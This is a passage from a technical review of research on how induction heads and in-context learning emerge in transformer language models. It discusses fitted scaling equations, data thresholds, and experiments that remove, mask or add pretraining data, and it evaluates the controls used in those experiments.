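The choice of optimiser could matter even more. The quadratic delay arises because gradients shrink in proportion to 1/N², which makes plain gradient descent take smaller steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When the gradients contain little noise, this division would cancel much of the effect of N.

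### An equation for language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a numerical rule in ordinary language modelling. They trained models similar to GPT-2, with 50 to 350 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also included six Pythia models.

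For each model, they followed the highest induction score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve. They took the first bend as the start of formation. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer produced no induction heads. For the other 35 models, the number of weight updates before formation started was roughly

U = e^13.26 × B^−0.37 × C^−0.62,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens. This equation doesn't follow from a theory of training. Aoyama and colleagues chose its form and estimated its three numbers from the runs.

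The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times makes the equation look more accurate than it is. The three numbers came from the same runs used to calculate the correlation. The times are also measured in tokens, so both the predicted and the observed U are multiplied by BC. Since BC varies about 4,000-fold between runs, the predicted and observed times would be strongly correlated even if the equation predicted U poorly.

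A better test is to predict runs that were not used in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, repeating this until they had predicted every model once. The equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out groups. This is a success, but it mostly tests interpolation, because the models in the fit covered much the same range as the held-out ones. A harder test would be to fit the equation to small batches and short contexts and then predict the largest runs.

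Aoyama and colleagues also trained six configurations with three random seeds each. The averages show where the equation works less well.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

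All the predictions are within a factor of 1.6, but the equation overestimates the effect of increasing context length and batch size at the large end of both ranges and underestimates it at the small end. It predicts that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens will reduce the number of updates by 35%, and that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 will reduce it by 40%. The observed reductions were 11% and 16%. The true relationship seems to flatten, and a single power law averages the steeper and flatter parts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the equation may hold only until the benefits of larger batches and contexts run out.

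Model size had no significant effect, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a hundredfold increase in size could still change the time by a factor of up to about 1.8 in either direction. The six Pythia models extend the range to 6.9 billion weights, but they all have the same batch size and context length, so the equation predicts the same time for each, about 390 updates. That falls between the saved checkpoints at 256 and 512 updates, which are too far apart to reveal small differences between sizes.

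### How often repetition is reliable

The equation doesn't account for what the text contains, so Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often these repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

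They generated 64-token sequences from the statistics of web text, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each, and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 they formed, but with the values reversed they didn't, even though both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. This rules out the simple theory that only the number of repeated pairs matters. The fitted boundary is

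reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378,

which requires a reliability of 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

Near the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In fully artificial data with a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the tokens had a Zipfian distribution, fell into categories with similar successors and depended on the token before them. When repetition was very frequent and reliable, the distribution and the categories no longer mattered. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding about Zipfian data and suggests that the finding applies mainly when repetition alone is barely enough.

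But the boundary doesn't carry over to ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. One likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A surname may follow a first name every time, while "the" has a different successor almost every time, and a few reliable cases may be enough to train induction heads. The artificial sequences gave every token the same chance of repeating its successor, which Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic.

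The absence of an induction head is also ambiguous in these experiments. Every run ended after a billion tokens, so some models on the side of the boundary where induction heads were missing might have formed one later.

### One change in the data, several possible causes

Muşat and colleagues predict that longer contexts delay induction heads, while Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. Both can be right, because lengthening the context has different effects in the two set-ups. Muşat and colleagues score only one prediction per sequence and average over infinite data, so extra pairs act only as distractors. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context adds predictions to each update, and in natural text it also adds repeated pairs. The easy cases remain too, since the 64th token of a 1,024-token sequence still has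 only 63 tokens before it.

The direction of the effect depends on whether time is measured in updates or training tokens. According to Aoyama and colleagues' equation, quadrupling the context reduces the number of updates to 42% of its original value but raises the number of tokens by 69%.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies the difficulty of retrieval more directly, with tasks in which a model has to find the relevant token among many others. Aoyama and colleagues note that longer contexts delayed learning on these tasks. They suspect that the same difficulty could eventually delay the formation of induction heads in language models, once extra tokens and repetitions stop helping. The longest contexts in one of their own sweeps seemed to cause a delay, but they don't know whether retrieval difficulty was the reason.

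One way to separate these effects is to keep the number of tokens per update constant by shrinking the batch as the context grows. The equation then becomes

U ∝ C^−0.25,

so quadrupling the context would still reduce the number of updates, but only to 71%. More repetition might explain the remaining effect. To test repetition alone, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and selected passages with more or fewer repeated pairs. With more repetition, the induction score rose more steeply, but formation didn't start significantly earlier (p = 0.12). That is weak evidence against an effect on timing, because the sweep contained only a handful of models and the trend was towards earlier formation.

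Batch size is also confounded with the learning rate schedule. Every run saw a billion tokens, so runs with larger batches had fewer updates, and their learning rate began to fall at an earlier update. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, formation started about 5% of the way through training, when the learning rate was still near its peak. With 512 sequences, it started 43% of the way through, when a standard cosine schedule would have reduced the learning rate to about 60% of its peak. Some of the flattening at large batch sizes may come from this schedule.

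A delay alone can therefore fit several theories. Repeating the relevant pair in the context could help distinguish them, because they predict effects of different sizes. Muşat and colleagues (2025) suggest that burstiness shortens the effective context. If b occurrences of the pair reduce the effective length from N to N/b, formation should become b² times faster. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), from an overlapping group, instead implies that the learning signal becomes about b times stronger when the other pairs in the context are irrelevant. With four occurrences, the predicted speed-up is 16-fold under the first account and about 4-fold under the second.

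Measuring part of the circuit instead of the overall delay can also help. Singh and colleagues did this with clamping and showed that more characters slow matching, while more labels slow copying. Changing less of the data, for example by removing only chosen pretraining samples, leaves fewer other differences to control for.

### A threshold for copying the previous token

Theories can also predict how much data a mechanism needs. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a data threshold for a head that copies the previous token, which is the first step of the induction circuit. The model has a single attention layer and trains on P random sequences of length L made from V different tokens.

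The analysis uses Bayesian statistics to calculate how probable each attention pattern is, given the training data and a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step. The symmetry of the task reduces this to comparing two patterns: attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and attention to the previous token only.

With softmax attention, even attention is the more probable pattern when P is small. The copying pattern becomes more probable when P reaches a value that grows roughly as

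P* ∝ L ln²L.

At that point, the predicted attention jumps from one pattern to the other, a change physicists call a first-order phase transition. In Lavie and colleagues' main example, the jump happens at about 300 sequences. Without the softmax, the theory predicts that uniform attention appears first and copying gradually replaces it, around a value of P that grows as L^1.5 V^0.5.

Lavie and colleagues trained networks with Adam and also sampled them with noisy gradient steps, while varying P, L and V. The transitions closely matched the predictions under both methods. The sweep over L barely distinguishes the two formulas, because going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies L ln²L by 8.2 and L^1.5 by 8. The shape of the change is stronger evidence, since copying appeared abruptly with softmax and gradually without it.

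The theory predicts which pattern should dominate at equilibrium, after training has run its course. It does not directly predict how long gradient descent takes to get there or what happens on the way. P is the number of training sequences, so the jump at P = 300 is between separate training runs, not between moments in one run. Lavie and colleagues point out that a pattern being the most probable does not mean an optimiser will find it. In their plots, the paths of real training runs don't follow the slope of the probability landscape, because training changes the weights, not the attention pattern itself.

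Lavie and colleagues connect the theory to the end point of training. In the limit they study, finding the most probable pattern corresponds to gradient descent with weight decay, which would explain why the trained networks agree with the predictions. However, some runs without softmax got stuck in worse solutions, and the team reported only those that reached the best one, as all the softmax runs did.

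Lavie and colleagues also conclude that nothing observable gives advance warning of copying in softmax models. Their theory supports this only for comparisons between fully trained models given increasing amounts of data. Within a single run that has enough data, attention could still shift gradually before the model's predictions improve, and a progress measure could detect that shift.

### Continuing training on less data

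If the amount of training data determines which of two solutions a model learns, it should be possible to reverse the outcome by removing data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tested this for grokking in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger scores for the right answers with the same total size of weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits. Memorising requires a larger total size of weights for every additional example, whereas a general algorithm requires the same total however many examples there are.

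Suppose that the weight-decay penalty is 1 unit per example for memorising and 2,000 units in total for the general algorithm. Memorising then has the smaller penalty below 2,000 examples and the larger one above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay increases both penalties in the same proportion, so it shouldn't move the crossover.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes an experiment in which models that had already generalised on modular addition were trained further on a smaller subset of the data. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from perfect to low, which the paper calls ungrokking. The strength of weight decay affected how fast accuracy fell but not its final level. When the training set was close to the critical size below which accuracy collapses, some models generalised late and only partly.

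This is one of the strongest tests of its kind, because the theory predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If grokking were only a slow search for the general solution, we would not expect a model to lose that solution after finding it. Ordinary forgetting is also unlikely to explain the effect, since the new data contain nothing that conflicts with the old.

Later work has challenged efficiency as a general explanation of grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking in a two-layer network without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced some failures to grok without weight decay to rounding errors in the softmax. When they prevented these errors, models grokked without weight decay. Weight decay therefore can't be the cause in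 every case, although it may still explain the reversal in models that use it.

Gu and colleagues prevented grokking by withholding a large strip of the addition table, so the threshold may depend on where the training examples fall in the table as well as how many there are.

### Heads that compete and then specialise

When a task has more than two possible solutions, the amount of data can determine how far learning gets. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studied a task in which each token depends on the 12 tokens before it, divided into three groups of four. The most recent group has the most influence. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by using one head for each group.

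The heads came to divide the work this way gradually. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The model's predictions went through matching stages, first resembling those of a model that could see only the nearest four tokens, then those of one that could see eight.

To explain this, Yüksel and colleagues simplified the task to a regression problem with one position per group. If head k has attention sₖ and value matrix Vₖ, the loss, apart from noise, becomes

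L = ½‖G − Σ Vₖ ⊗ sₖ‖²,

where G contains the true contribution of every position and ⊗ combines a matrix with a vector. They then analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Heads that start out identical and slightly favour the most important position all converge on it, and each supplies an equal part of its contribution. Real heads start slightly apart. If their initial differences are at most ε, the theorem guarantees that they stay close to the shared path for a time proportional to ln(1/ε). Reducing the differences from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this guaranteed time.

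In the next stage, if one head starts to learn the second position's contribution, V′, while 90% of its attention is still on the first position, it adds 0.9V′ in the wrong place. The other two heads should each learn to subtract 0.45V′ until that head has shifted its attention. Yüksel and colleagues also found this compensation in a small transformer trained on the original task. Many theories predict stages in the loss, but few would predict that heads temporarily cancel part of another head's output.

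Competition followed by specialisation also appeared when Yüksel and colleagues changed the order of importance, the weights within a group, the overlap between groups, the number of heads, the scale of the initial weights and the optimiser. Removing layer normalisation and residual connections or merging the query and key matrices made little difference. Smaller initial weights slowed learning, which is consistent with the theory. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and the model learned only the first group. They didn't test whether the delay grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, which would be a stricter test of the theory.

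The number of stages was less stable. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned them in only two stages, first one group and then the other two together. Larger differences in importance separated the stages more clearly. But Yüksel and colleagues created these differences by strengthening the more important groups while leaving the weakest unchanged, which also made the sequences more predictable and the gradients larger. A sweep that kept the total strength constant would show how much of the effect comes from the differences themselves.

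Smaller datasets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 training samples, the model relied on the two most important groups and gave little weight to the third, even after it began to fit noise in the data.

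## Removing, masking or adding pretraining data

Researchers can remove, mask or add a chosen part of a language model's pretraining text while leaving most of the text unchanged. Three groups have done this to study whether the growth of induction heads drives in-context learning. Timing and ablation evidence from Olsson and colleagues suggested that it does, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

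The new experiments are forms of counterfactual retraining, which means repeating a training run with one factor changed and the rest held fixed. They change the data, or the share of it that counts towards the loss, rather than the induction heads themselves, so any effect on in-context learning could come through the heads or by another route. If the heads and in-context learning both improve, a causal link between them is plausible but unproven. A run in which in-context learning develops while the heads stay weak is more informative, because it means that this kind of in-context learning does not require strong heads.

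### Tracing a head back to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training samples that cause a particular attention head to form. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models (14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights) with the original data order and random seeds, but saved checkpoints more often than Pythia's developers had.

The method starts by picking a strong induction head in each model and finding the window of training in which its induction score rose. For the smallest model, the analysis covered steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain about a million samples.

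They then defined a second quantity, f, that measures how well the head does its job. They gave the model random sequences that repeat and added up how much the head's own output raised the score of each correct next token. This measures copying as well as attention. A version based on attention alone picked out less effective samples.

The next step uses an influence function, which estimates how a result would change if one training sample counted slightly more, without any retraining. For a sample z,

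I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, ∇f is the gradient of f, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss gradient changes as the weights move. Giving z more weight moves the model in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by ∇f estimates how much this move raises f. Chen and colleagues restricted the formula to the query, key, value and output weights of the chosen head.

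Suppose there is only one weight. If the gradient on z is −2, the gradient of f is 3 and the Hessian is 4, then I(z) = 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. This positive score means that training more on z should strengthen the head. If the gradient on z were +2, the score would be −1.5 and z would weaken the head. For a real head, computing and inverting the exact Hessian takes too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximated it from statistics of each layer's inputs and gradients.

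The formula also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true in the middle of training. Restricting the formula to one head leaves out indirect effects. For example, a sample that teaches the first layer to attend to the previous token also helps the induction head, but the sample's score doesn't include that effect. The scores are therefore best used to choose which samples to test.

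For the test, Chen and colleagues ranked all the samples in the window and retrained each model twice. In one run they deleted the top samples by discarding their gradients, and in the other they inserted extra copies. They give the limit as 10% of the samples, which refers to the window and not to the whole of pretraining. For the 14-million-weight model, this meant 100,000 of 1,024,000 samples. (The duplication run for the largest model went slightly over, with 100,000 of 819,200.)

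Deleting the top samples delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

The top samples ranked by influence were highly repetitive. They included XML files with the same tags over and over, LaTeX, computer code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether repeated word pairs explained the effect, Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same two- and three-token phrases and similar text types. The top samples still had a larger effect, so short repeated phrases alone don't explain it. However, the control set may have contained fewer long repeats, which induction heads exploit best.

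Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the other induction heads, while their estimated influence on most non-induction heads was about ten times smaller. The method therefore seems to find data from which the model learns induction in general. This matters for the main question because changing only one of several redundant heads would probably have little effect on in-context learning.

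### Faster formation, similar end point

The influential samples appear to change how fast the head forms, not whether it forms. The runs with deleted and duplicated samples eventually reached similar head scores, and the head's score still rose when Chen and colleagues discarded 95% of the samples in the window at random. They reach much the same conclusion when they discuss these results, although they also describe the top samples as necessary for the head's development. They found influential samples spread evenly through the window, so a sudden supply of good examples does not explain the jump in the induction score.

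Neither result shows that induction heads can form without repetition. Chen and colleagues estimate that the top 10% of samples account for at most about half of the total influence, so deleting them leaves many weaker examples. Discarding 95% of samples at random keeps one in twenty of the influential ones, and each update still uses about 51 sequences, or 105,000 tokens. To test whether repetition is necessary, an experimenter would have to remove the training signal that repetition provides from every sample.

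Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning on Wikipedia articles, as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. In-context learning improved when they duplicated the influential samples and got worse when they deleted them, along with the induction score. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

The experiment shows that the data caused both changes. It is less certain that the stronger head caused the better in-context learning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a confounder is possible. Pages of repetitive XML could strengthen any mechanism that benefits from repetition, including unmeasured ones. Heads can also compensate for each other. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, so a single head's score may be a poor measure of the model's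 total capacity for induction.

In a follow-up experiment that clarifies the role of repetition, Chen and colleagues used another language model to turn the 2,000 most influential samples into about 900 templates, and generated artificial text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10% to 16%, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model. The templates keep the structure of the original samples but replace the content, so the effect seems to come from structure. In a separate check, adding data this way hardly changed the models' loss on general text or their recall of facts, so the benefit was either narrow or too small for those tests to detect.

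### Dropping the loss on copied tokens

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the reward for copying throughout training. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but the loss omits the prediction of token xⱼ if the pair (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) has already occurred in the context, because the model could have made that prediction by induction. In A B C A B, the loss omits the second B, because B followed A earlier, but includes the second A, because A had not followed C before.

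The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the induction attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset heads that began to look like induction heads, a smaller model ended up with three times the usual number. Transformers evidently learn to copy as long as copying lowers the loss on their training data.

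In their main experiment, Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. HAPAX reduced accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence by 66%. In the normally trained model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, most of them abruptly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually.

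Training on fewer predictions doesn't explain HAPAX's low accuracy at continuing random sequences. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out as many predictions as HAPAX but choosing them at random. It continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX after the same number of steps.

They then tested two kinds of in-context learning by giving each model five worked examples followed by a new question. In extractive tasks, the answer is somewhere in the prompt, as when the model must pick the first of three listed words. In abstractive tasks, the model must produce something new, such as "Cairo" after examples that pair other countries with their capitals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, none of the worked examples has the same answer as the question.

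| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, no shared answers | HAPAX, no shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9 | 19.1 | – | – |
| Find a person's name (extractive) | 72.0 | 19.9 | – | – |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
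| News topic | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX did badly on extractive tasks, where the ordinary model was better in all but one of the cases with a significant difference. On abstractive tasks, the averages were close, and HAPAX was better in 13 of the 22 cases with a significant difference. Its clearest gains were in translation, grammar and vocabulary, and its largest losses were in classification.

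Classification may not test abstractive learning, because the model can often copy the right label from the worked examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore added a version in which the examples don't share the query's answer. The ordinary model's average was lower on this version, while the HAPAX model's was higher. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training, even though only one had gone through the usual phase change.

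The main results rest on one random seed for each kind of training, and the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Şahin and colleagues also trained two more seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format, and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. All showed the same general pattern. We can therefore be fairly confident that abstractive learning can develop without the usual phase change, but a gap of about one point between two averages may not be real.

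### What the mask teaches

HAPAX removes the reward for correct copying but still penalizes incorrect copying. Suppose that B follows A early in a text, and A later occurs twice more, followed first by B and then by C. Copying B would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, but only the second counts towards the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to avoid repeating itself.

There are signs of this inside the model. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Accuracy at continuing repeated passages of natural text also declined during training.

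A tendency to avoid repetition affects scores on both versions of the abstractive tests. A model with this tendency will tend to reject the right label when it appears among the examples, so the standard test may underestimate what the model has learned. The second test may overestimate it, because avoiding repetition helps when the examples exclude the right label. On sentiment, excluding the right label from the examples is enough to more than double the HAPAX model's score.

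The eight translation tasks and the four grammar and vocabulary tasks mostly avoid this problem because their answers rarely repeat. HAPAX averaged 6.1% on the translation tasks, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary model, and 39.8% on the grammar and vocabulary tasks, compared with 30.3%. Excluding shared answers hardly changed these figures. Both models scored low on translation, but together the two groups of tasks are the study's best evidence that abstractive learning survived.

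A stricter form of HAPAX also masked near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It masked 52.5% of tokens in total and reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences by 89%, but the average score on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9%. Perhaps abstractive learning needs a little copying ability, or the model had too few useful predictions left to learn from. Masking 52.5% of tokens at random would help to separate these explanations, but Şahin and colleagues ran a random-masking control only for the milder mask.

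One strong induction head also survived the milder mask. The experiment therefore shows that abstractive learning doesn't need the usual number of induction heads or their sudden appearance, but it can't show that a model with no induction heads would learn just as well.

The HAPAX results also cast doubt on how earlier studies measured in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues compared the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. By this measure, in-context learning got worse as HAPAX training went on, even while the model was getting better at abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only texts where copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and the two models hardly differed. The usual measure seems to track copying far more than other uses of context.

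### Adding snippets to copy

Researchers can also add examples that call for copying and see whether in-context learning improves. Sabry and Belz did this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They compared training on natural text alone with training on three mixtures. The first mixture added snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. The second repeated the tokens in reverse order, so the usual induction rule would predict the wrong token, and the third used both kinds of snippet. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

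All four versions of a model trained for the same number of updates, with the same number of tokens per update, so they used the same amount of computation. Each result is an average over three seeds.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity but didn't reliably improve in-context learning. Their detailed results support the first claim only for the two smaller model sizes. At those sizes, the mixtures produced slightly more heads with a positive induction score, and the strongest heads were two or three layers closer to the input. At a billion weights, natural text produced higher early peaks and more heads with a positive score, 12 compared with 6.

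They measured in-context learning in two ways. On 14 standard benchmarks with a few worked examples, models trained on the best mixture scored within 0.3 percentage points of those trained on natural text at every size. All the averages were between 22% and 25%, and models this small do poorly on several of the benchmarks, so a real difference could be hard to see. On 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but natural text was clearly better at a billion weights.

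That last result is consistent with induction heads helping, since the model with more induction activity did better. The evidence that stronger heads don't improve in-context learning comes from the two smaller sizes, where the snippets did increase induction activity but hardly changed performance.

Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this small, and compared this with ablating the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average on the 19 short tasks, first for induction heads and then for random ones.

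| Training data | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Repeated snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every case, so the finished models rely on them for these tasks. The damage was greatest after training on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates the computation in a few essential heads, while the snippets create redundant ones.

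This second conclusion is weaker than it looks. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the loss at 0.5 billion weights is 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 for repeated snippets, so the order reverses. At a billion weights, the loss is still largest for natural text, at 15.5 points, but reversed snippets are close at 13.6. Removing random heads improved the smallest model by 17%, which suggests the measurements are noisy. Removing heads cumulatively, as Bajaj and colleagues did, would be a better test of redundancy.

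When Sabry and Belz added repeated snippets, perplexity (e raised to the average loss) also rose, from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Reversed snippets raised it by about the same amount, so the harm doesn't depend on the direction of copying. Because total computation was fixed, every snippet replaced natural text. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that losing this text could have cancelled out a benefit from stronger induction heads.

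### Induction heads or copying?

Models can copy by means other than induction heads, though the three studies treat the two as nearly the same thing. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) changed the architecture instead of the data, adding an output component that can point to an earlier token and predict it directly. Models with 1.7 billion weights had 4 induction heads with this component, compared with 13 to 15 without it, but they copied random sequences better. In the version with ordinary attention, the score on long prompts with worked examples also rose from 20.7 to 28.3.

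The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to in-context learning when another component can do the copying. The result doesn't show that better copying caused the higher score, because the new component also sends a stronger training signal to the rest of the network. When Godey and Artzi blocked that signal, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Which disagreements are real?

The three data experiments differ in what they measure and in what else they change.

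| Experiment | Measure of in-context learning | What else changes | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues delete or duplicate samples | Lower loss late in a text than early in it | Repetition of every kind, and the share of XML, LaTeX and code | Duplicate the same samples but leave copyable tokens out of the loss |
| Şahin and colleagues mask copyable tokens | Accuracy on extractive and abstractive tasks | 31.7% fewer predictions, and a penalty for copying | Also mask the predictions where copying would fail |
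| Sabry and Belz add snippets | Benchmarks and short tasks with worked examples | Less natural text, and more random tokens | Add random snippets of the same length without repeats |

Chen and colleagues report direct evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, while Şahin and colleagues find the link weaker than expected. Most of the apparent conflict comes from how they measured in-context learning. Chen and colleagues used a difference in loss that mainly reflects copying, and Şahin and colleagues agree that this kind of in-context learning depends on what induction heads do. Chen and colleagues didn't report abstractive tasks for their altered models, so their results can't show whether the benefit extends to those tasks.

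Timing may partly explain the disagreement over added repetition. Chen and colleagues saw a benefit while the heads were forming, but head scores in their altered runs later converged. Sabry and Belz tested only finished models, and any early benefit could have disappeared by then. Testing in-context learning at checkpoints throughout their runs would show whether the snippets helped temporarily.

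Sabry and Belz's ablations don't contradict HAPAX either. Their 19 short tasks are a mix of extractive ones, such as choosing an item from a list, and abstractive ones, such as giving the length of a word. Removing induction heads could lower the average score by hurting performance only on the extractive tasks. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether this happened, without any new training.

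Researchers disagree over whether the induction phase change enables in-context learning in general, as Olsson and colleagues suggested and Chen and colleagues' broader conclusion implies. HAPAX is good evidence that the phase change isn't a precondition for simple abstractive tasks in models with 1 to 2.8 billion weights. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, because a model that can't use its usual method may learn another. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that suggests some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, so they can form without strong induction heads forming first, but in ordinary training they might still develop from induction heads.

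The controls in the table would narrow this down, but the one for HAPAX could remove more than half of the training signal. To neither reward nor penalise copying, the experimenter would have to leave out every prediction that follows a repeated token, and Godey and Artzi estimate that about 60% of the tokens in a common web dataset have already occurred within a context of about 4,000 tokens. This control would need its own comparison run with the same number of predictions left out at random.

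The control for Chen and colleagues' experiment takes less compute because their models are small. If duplicating the influential samples improved abstractive learning only when copyable tokens counted towards the loss, the benefit would probably come from learning to copy. If it improved abstractive learning either way, the model must also be learning something else from the samples. The smallest Pythia models may be too weak at abstractive tasks to show a difference, so the experiment would probably need models with at least about a billion weights, the size at which Şahin and colleagues could measure a difference.
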